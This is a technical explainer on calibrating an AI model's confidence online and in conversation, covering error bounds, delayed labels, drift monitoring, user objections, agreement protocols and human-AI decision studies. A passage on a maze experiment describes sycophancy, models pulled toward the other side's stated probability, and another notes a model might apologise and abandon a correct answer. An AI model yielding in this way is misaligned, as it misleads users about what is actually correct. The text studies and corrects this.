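The best algorithms, including that of Noarov and colleagues, keep the total error after T rounds to about T^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This gives a total error of 100 after 1,000 rounds, an average of 0.1 per answer, and 10,000 after a million rounds, an average of 0.01.

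The exponent comes from balancing rounding error against noise. Over T rounds with m score values, rounding adds at most about T/m to the total error. Each value has about T/m labels, whose sum varies by about √(T/m) through chance, so the m values together add about √(mT). With a million rounds and 100 values, both errors are about 10,000. Fewer values would increase the rounding error, and more would increase the noise.

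In January 2026, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proved that no algorithm can improve on this exponent in general. In the hard example, the algorithm knows the true probability that each answer is right, but the labels are still random, so noise builds up if it reports those probabilities. It might try to cancel the noise by misreporting, for instance by giving 0.6 to an answer with a true probability of 0.65. The proof uses three groups to show that this fails: answers scored well above their true probability, well below it, and close to it. Frequent misreporting creates a large error in one of the first two groups, while accurate reporting leaves the noise in the third.

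Those three groups depend on the score. If groups may depend only on the question and answer, the same limit holds for families of about (log T)³ groups. It doesn't hold for a small, fixed number of such groups, because the developer can run a separate plain calibration algorithm for each combination of groups, and plain calibration can do slightly better than T^(2/3). The best possible exponent for plain calibration is at least 0.543. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* notes that multicalibration is no harder online than with a fixed calibration set, whereas plain calibration is harder online.

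These are worst cases. Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that does better on easier sequences without knowing in advance which ones are easy. It starts with a single score, 0.5, and adds finer scores only where it has used the existing ones often enough to justify the extra noise. For plain calibration over T rounds, its error grows like √T if the true accuracy is stable, and like √(JT) if the accuracy is stable within each of J stretches. Over a million rounds with four stretches, the error is about 2,000 instead of the worst-case 10,000, but with 100 stretches the advantage disappears.

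Even when accuracy changes from one question to the next, it can be easy to track if group membership predicts it. For example, questions might fall into four levels of difficulty, with a group for each cut-off between levels.

The online guarantee covers the whole sequence, so errors in different periods can cancel. An assistant that was 20 points overconfident in January and 20 points underconfident in February could look calibrated over both months. A developer who needs calibration within each month can add months as groups, though each month has fewer answers to average its error over.

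### Late and missing labels

An assistant rarely learns at once whether an answer was right. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, give the example of a doctor who predicts a disease but learns the outcome only at a follow-up visit. For tests built from a fixed set of features, they proved that the total error over T rounds grows at most like √(T + D), where D is the sum of all the delays. If each label in a million rounds arrives 1,000 rounds late, √(T + D) is about 32,000, compared with about 1,400 when every label arrives before the next round. The average error still shrinks as T grows, unless typical delays grow in proportion to T.

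Missing labels are a worse problem when the score affects which ones are missing. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a clinic that checks only answers scored below 0.75 learns nothing about the rest. Farina and Perdomo solve this by having the algorithm occasionally output an exploratory forecast, which is certain to reveal the label, and giving those labels extra weight. The error over T rounds then grows like T^(3/4), and over a million rounds about 3% of forecasts are exploratory. The guarantee also requires that the labels' values not depend on the algorithm's current forecast. A developer who can pay annotators can instead have a random sample of answers labelled, whatever their scores, without showing users exploratory scores.

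Random sampling also makes late labels easier to handle. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) shows that error estimates from randomly chosen answers remain valid when labels are delayed, although they are less precise until the labels arrive. Estimates from user reports don't remain valid in the same way. If people report wrong answers within a day but take weeks to confirm right ones, the newest labels will make the assistant look worse than it is.

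### What to monitor and when to recalibrate

Developers can track the mix of questions without labels by counting how often each group occurs, but they can't tell from these counts whether confidence is still right. The domain-corrected score stayed right after the move to 90% medicine, whereas new guidelines can lower accuracy even if users keep asking the same questions. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, warn that alarms for changes in data are a poor measure of how those changes affect performance. Their own method estimates that effect for classifiers on tabular data, but it assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so developers still need fresh labels to detect a change in that relation.

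The most useful counts are the share of questions in no group and the growth of groups that were rare in the calibration set, because the original guarantee is weakest for these questions. When either rises sharply, the developer should label more answers to the questions involved.

For the main domains, a steady random sample works well. With 200 labelled medical answers a week at a score of 0.7, the standard error is 3.2 points. A fall in accuracy to 55% would be 4.6 standard errors in the first week. A fall to 65% would be only 1.5 standard errors in the first week, but 3.1 after four weeks. The betting method described earlier suits weekly checks better than an ordinary significance test. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) uses a running bet of this kind to monitor a system that retrieves documents to answer questions. Late labels don't invalidate the bet as long as the delay doesn't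 depend on the outcome. The developer processes labels in the order they arrive and fixes each bet before seeing the next batch.

If accuracy in medicine falls, the developer should compare the new labels with the old ones within finer cells. If the assistant is still right on 60% of medical questions that ask for a number and 80% of the others, only the mix of questions has changed. The developer can then keep the old labels and add question type as a group. If accuracy has also fallen within those cells, the old labels in those cells are out of date and the developer needs new ones. The developer should also audit each new version of the assistant before release, because accuracy may have changed in any cell.

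The previous section gave the expected gain from recalibrating as the squared gap minus 2a(1 − a)/n, which can help a developer decide when to recalibrate. After one week with 200 labels, an observed fall from 70% to 55% gives an expected gain of 0.0225 − 0.0025 = 0.02, so the developer should recalibrate at once. An observed fall to 65% gives only 0.0025 − 0.0023 = 0.0002, so the developer would lose almost nothing by waiting for more labels.

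## Applying the standard when a user disagrees

When a user replies "that's wrong", the assistant has information it didn't have when it set its confidence. Multicalibration can treat the objection like any other property of a case. The answers that users object to form a group, and the assistant's confidence within that group has to match its accuracy.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.8, half in medicine and half in geography, and gets 80% right in each subject. Users then object to 200 of the answers.

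| | Objections | Right | Accuracy | No objection | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80 | 30 | 37.5% | 420 | 370 | 88.1% |
| Geography | 120 | 70 | 58.3% | 380 | 330 | 86.8% |
| All | 200 | 100 | 50% | 800 | 700 | 87.5% |

Before the user replies, 0.8 is the right confidence in both subjects. After an objection it should fall to 0.5, and without one it should rise to 0.875. These two changes lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375. An assistant that lowered its confidence after objections but otherwise stayed at 0.8 would have a mean confidence of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, which is 6 percentage points too low. Silence is evidence only if the user has read the answer, so it may be safer to count explicit acceptance instead.

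A confidence of 0.5 after every objection is still 12.5 points too high in medicine and 8 points too low in geography. When confidence accounts for both subject and objection, an objection should lower it by 42.5 points in medicine but only 22 in geography, possibly because the medical users are clinicians who object mainly when they know better. The accuracy of the disputed answers differs by 21 points between the two subjects, which is about three standard errors, so 200 labelled objections are enough to detect the difference but not to calibrate ten score values in each subject.

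Low confidence in the assistant's answer doesn't mean the user is right. Suppose users propose an alternative each time, and the alternative is right in 35 of the 80 medical cases and 30 of the 120 geography cases. The user's answer is more likely to be right in medicine (44% against 37.5%), but the assistant should keep its own answer in geography (58% against 25%). The developer has to label the users' alternatives as well to make this comparison.

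### Conversation calibration

Users can also reply with a probability of their own, and both sides can then revise. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, study such conversations between a person and a model. Their example is a doctor who works with a diagnostic model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as a patient's reaction to touch. For an assistant, the two sides can estimate the probability that its answer is correct:

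1. A case arrives, and each side sees its own information about it.
2. The model states a probability.
3. The user replies with a probability.
4. If the last two probabilities are within ε of each other, the conversation ends. Otherwise the model states a new one, the user replies again, and so on.
5. Both sides learn the correctness label and move on to the next case.

*Conversation calibration* requires each side's probability to be right given what the other side has just said. In round k,

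Pr(y = 1 | p(k) = v, p(k − 1) = v′) = v, for every pair of values v and v′ that occurs,

where p(k) is the probability stated in round k and the average runs over all conversations that get that far. If the assistant moves to 0.6 after users say 0.3, then 60% of the answers in those conversations should be right. This is multicalibration with one group for each value the other side might have just given.

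The definition uses only the last message, which keeps the number of groups small. If a message can take ten values, this creates ten groups, whereas using the last four messages would create 10,000. Collina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that adds this property to any existing model. The algorithm keeps the model's prediction in the first round and learns later predictions from the labels of past conversations, as in online multicalibration.

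### Why calibrated parties come to agree

If both sides have conversation calibration, their probabilities come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of conversations. Their final probabilities also have a lower average squared error than either side's first ones.

The proof resembles the one that limits the number of patches. If the user is calibrated, half of the answers are right in conversations where the assistant has just said 0.8 and the user replies 0.5. The average squared error is 0.25 for the user's number and 0.25 + 0.3² = 0.34 for the assistant's. In general, when a calibrated reply differs from the previous message by more than ε, it lowers the average squared error in those conversations by more than ε². As long as more than a share δ of all conversations remains unsettled, each round lowers the overall error by at least ε²δ. The error starts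 at 1 or less, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

With ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is 1,000 rounds, far more than any user would tolerate. This is a worst case, and the bound is lower if the assistant starts out more accurate. If its Brier score is already 0.16, the same argument allows at most about 160 further rounds. But real calibration is only approximate, and the formal version of the theorem allows 2,000 rounds and requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) past conversations, which is a billion here. For an assistant, the useful part of the result is that a calibrated change of mind improves accuracy on average, even if the conversation stops long before the two sides agree.

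The theorem builds on a result in economics from 1976, when Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows, and so on, the probabilities must be equal. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that such people reach approximate agreement after about 1/(ε²δ) messages. Collina and colleagues prove the same rate without assuming shared starting beliefs or perfect reasoning. They also prove that anyone who updates perfectly from correct starting beliefs automatically has conversation calibration, so the older setting is a special case.

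Most users don't think in probabilities. In a second version of the protocol, both sides name only the action they would take, such as relying on the answer or checking it. They agree when each side considers the other's action at most ε worse than its own. The bound on the number of rounds falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 in the example.

### Agreeing without pooling what each side knows

Two calibrated parties can agree immediately and still miss an answer they could have reached by sharing what they know. Suppose a drug has two formulations, and a dose is right exactly when the assistant has assumed the one the clinic stocks. The assistant knows which formulation it assumed, and the clinic knows which one it has, but each considers the other's equally likely to be either. Both therefore give the dose a 0.5 probability of being right and agree in the first exchange. If either had named its formulation,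 the other would have known whether the dose was right.

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, use the abstract form of this example and work out when agreement does pool information. They strengthen the requirement on each side so that, among conversations with the same last two messages, no rule in a chosen class that uses only that side's information may predict better than the side's own number. They also need a condition on the problem: whenever some rule that uses both sides' information beats a constant guess, some rule that uses only one side's information must beat it too. The final predictions are then at least as accurate as the best joint rule in the class. The drug example fails this condition because neither side's information is useful alone.

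To get this guarantee, a human user would have to learn from many rounds of many conversations. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) reduces this burden by having each party learn once and then pass its predictions along a network. That suits a chain of programs better than a user who argues back. In the drug example, the practical remedy is for the assistant to ask which formulation the clinic has.

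### A test with language models that give in

A model that is too easily swayed needs a correction that takes the other side's message into account. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, describe such a model with the formula

reported probability = 0.5 + c × (p − 0.5) + λ × (q − 0.5),

where p is the probability it should report and q is what the other side just said. The factor c makes reports too bold or too timid, and λ measures *sycophancy*, here the pull towards the other side's number. With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, a report of 0.6 means 0.7 if the other side said 0.3, but only 0.5 if the other side said 0.7. Plain calibration would average the two cases. A correction that sees both numbers can recover p exactly.

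Shi and colleagues tested the idea on mazes. Two copies of a model each saw half the cells of a six-by-six maze and exchanged messages over four rounds about the next move. For three of the four models, including GPT-5, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct each probability based on the previous message, and gave the models the corrected numbers in their prompts. After four rounds, the share of mazes solved at least doubled for every model.

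Part of that gain had little to do with disagreement. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well as the correction, while for GPT-5 the correction did slightly better. Both sides were cooperative models, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people behave when they object.

### When a person's judgement adds information

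An objection is worth using if it predicts errors that the score misses, even if the person who objects is less accurate than the model. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn this into a method. They sort cases into sets within which no model in a chosen class can predict the outcome much better than a constant, and then check whether human judgement predicts it there. If it does, a simple regression on the human's prediction beats every model in the class. Within each set, the squared error falls by at least

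4 × Cov(y, h)² − 2α,

where h is the human's prediction, Cov is its covariance with the outcome, and α measures how much predictive power the models still have.

In the worked example, let h be 0 for an objection and 1 otherwise, and suppose no model can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, so α = 0. The covariance is 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.06, so the formula gives a minimum improvement of 0.0144. The actual improvement was 0.0225. If users objected at random, the covariance would be 0 and the objections would have no weight in the regression.

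Alur and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms and 500 images. The majority vote of five radiologists supplied the correct labels, and three others served as the human experts. In detecting a collapsed lung, the three were no better overall than the algorithms. But on 148 of the images, or 29.6%, all eight algorithms reported a collapse, and there the radiologists' opinions still carried information. The published error rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients, or 72%, had the condition. They also imply how far each radiologist's opinion should have moved that figure:

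| Radiologist | Had the condition when the radiologist said yes | Had it when the radiologist said no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% of 113 | 49% of 35 |
| 2 | 78% of 99 | 59% of 49 |
| 3 | 74% of 133 | 47% of 15 |

Replacing the algorithms' verdict with a radiologist's would hardly have improved accuracy. The algorithms were right on 72% of these images, as were two of the radiologists, and the third was right on 66%. The benefit comes from adjusting the algorithms' probability in light of the radiologist's answer. One radiologist's "no" may deserve more weight than another's, although the counts are small. Other radiologists supplied the correct labels from the same images, so part of the apparent expertise could be a shared way of reading X-rays.

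A second study had an outcome that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm using 33 features of the photographs was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of participants. A decision tree with up to five levels could find no substantial error in the algorithm's predictions. Yet at every level of the algorithm's score, people's guesses still helped predict the result.

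Users can also ignore a score in some cases and follow it in others. One doctor might override it for patients over 65, another for those with high blood pressure. Alur and colleagues prove that a suitably multicalibrated score performs nearly as well as the best available score for every such doctor, provided the groups include those defined by the doctors' rules for when to follow it. The guarantee weakens as a doctor follows the score less often.

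### Calibrating to the user's own confidence

A calibrated score can mislead even a sensible user because it averages over what different users already believe. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers a score of 0.6 and another 100 a score of 0.8, and users say beforehand whether they doubt each answer.

| Score | Right when the user doubts the answer | Right when the user trusts it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
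| 0.6 | 35 of 50 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 60% |
| 0.8 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 60 of 60 (100%) | 80% |

A doubtful user who relies on answers with at least a 60% chance of being right should accept answers scored 0.6 and check those scored 0.8, but could not tell this from the scores alone. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that such cases exist for a broad range of payoffs. They call a score *aligned* if the chance of being right never falls when the score or the user's confidence rises and the other does not fall. Multicalibration with one group for each level of user confidence is enough to align the score. In this example, it would replace 0.6 and 0.8 with 0.7 and 0.5 for doubtful users, and with 0.5 and 1 for trusting ones.

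They also analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people in four tasks, such as dating paintings and recognising cities. Across the tasks, people raised their confidence more when the AI's confidence was higher, whatever they had believed before. People with AI advice did better than the AI alone in the city task, where the scores were almost perfectly aligned, and worse in the other three. But the tasks differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment.

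*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They stated their confidence, saw the AI's, and could then change their guess. The AI's confidence was calibrated for everyone, but the researchers controlled which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, the visible cards misled participants in the same direction as the AI. When participants began with the less likely colour, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the likelier one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group.

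A fourth group saw cards chosen in the same misleading way, but the researchers had used data from 302 other people to multicalibrate the AI's confidence to participants' own confidence. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12. Participants ended up favouring the likelier colour about 2 points more often. The evidence of a gain was strong for those who had favoured that colour from the start and weak for the others. This 2-point gain is a fairer estimate of what correcting the AI's confidence achieves than the 15-point difference, because that comparison also changed which cards people saw.

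Alignment may help more over time. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures how much a user loses while learning when to trust an AI. If the user has H confidence levels and the AI has B, the loss over T decisions can grow like √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, the user only has to learn one cut-off for each of their own confidence levels, and the loss grows at most like √(H × T × log T). With 4 user levels, 100 AI levels and 10,000 decisions, alignment reduces the loss from about 2,000 to about 600, ignoring constants. Data from two earlier experiments suggest that the advantage can survive moderate misalignment.

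### Uncalibrated, strategic and changing users

Agreement requires both sides to be calibrated, but the assistant's calibration doesn't depend on the user's. Suppose a user replies 0.1 to everything. The assistant learns from the labels that this reply carries no information and stays at 0.8. The two never agree, but the assistant stays calibrated. Users' confidence is usually informative, though. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), people's confidence on a five-point scale rose with their accuracy. This is weaker than calibration, but the assistant can still learn from it.

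Some users object because they want a particular answer, such as a patient who wants a prescription. Suppose such users object to another 100 answers in the worked example, all of them right. Now 200 of 300 objections concern right answers, so confidence after an objection should be 0.67. The assistant is still calibrated, but honest objections lower its confidence less, and the strategic users have lowered its confidence in 100 right answers from 0.875 to 0.67. A separate group for these users would solve the problem if the developer could recognise them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) analyses strategic behaviour by several AI agents with their own aims. It assumes that some mixture of those aims matches the user's, which doesn't help when a user games the assistant.

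Even honest users may change their habits once the assistant starts to yield. Suppose they begin to object to 200 more answers, chosen as if at random from those they used to accept. About 175 of these are right, so accuracy after an objection rises from 50% to 69% (275 of 400). An assistant that still drops its confidence to 0.5 is now 19 points too low. Reweighting the old labels can't repair the score, because the mix of questions and the assistant's accuracy on each are unchanged, while an objection is now weaker evidence of an error.

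Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, conclude that a correction fitted in advance won't work when people react to the AI over several rounds. They also object that agreement protocols treat the two sides as equals, although the human is responsible for the decision. In their alternative, both sides propose sets of possible answers. The AI may only rarely drop the right answer if the user already had it, and must usually add it if the user missed it. An algorithm adjusts the AI's sets after each case and keeps the rates of both failures near their chosen limits over time, without assumptions about the user. It did so in simulated medical conversations and in an experiment with people solving picture puzzles. But it needs the correct answer after every case, which an assistant often doesn't get.

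The way the assistant displays its confidence can also affect how users reply. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, therefore treat the display as a choice and learn from past interactions what tends to follow each option. A developer applying this would record what the user saw before objecting. An objection to an answer displayed at 95% confidence may deserve more weight than an objection to the same answer displayed at 60%, but the developer needs labels for both cases to find out.

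### A corrected score outside the model

A separate program that lowers a score from 0.8 to 0.5 doesn't change the model that writes the reply. The model could still write that its answer is right, or apologise and drop a correct answer while the program's score stays high. By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own internal signals influence whether it answers. Strengthening the signal for high confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, made it decline fewer questions, and weakening the signal made it decline more.

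The developer therefore has to make the reply depend on the score. The developer can put the corrected probability in the prompt, as in the maze experiment, but the model may not use it well. It is more reliable to let the program choose the answer and have the model explain it. In the worked example, the program would adopt the user's alternative in medicine and keep the assistant's answer in geography, and the reply would give the probability in both cases. The developer should then audit the replies themselves, because users act on them.
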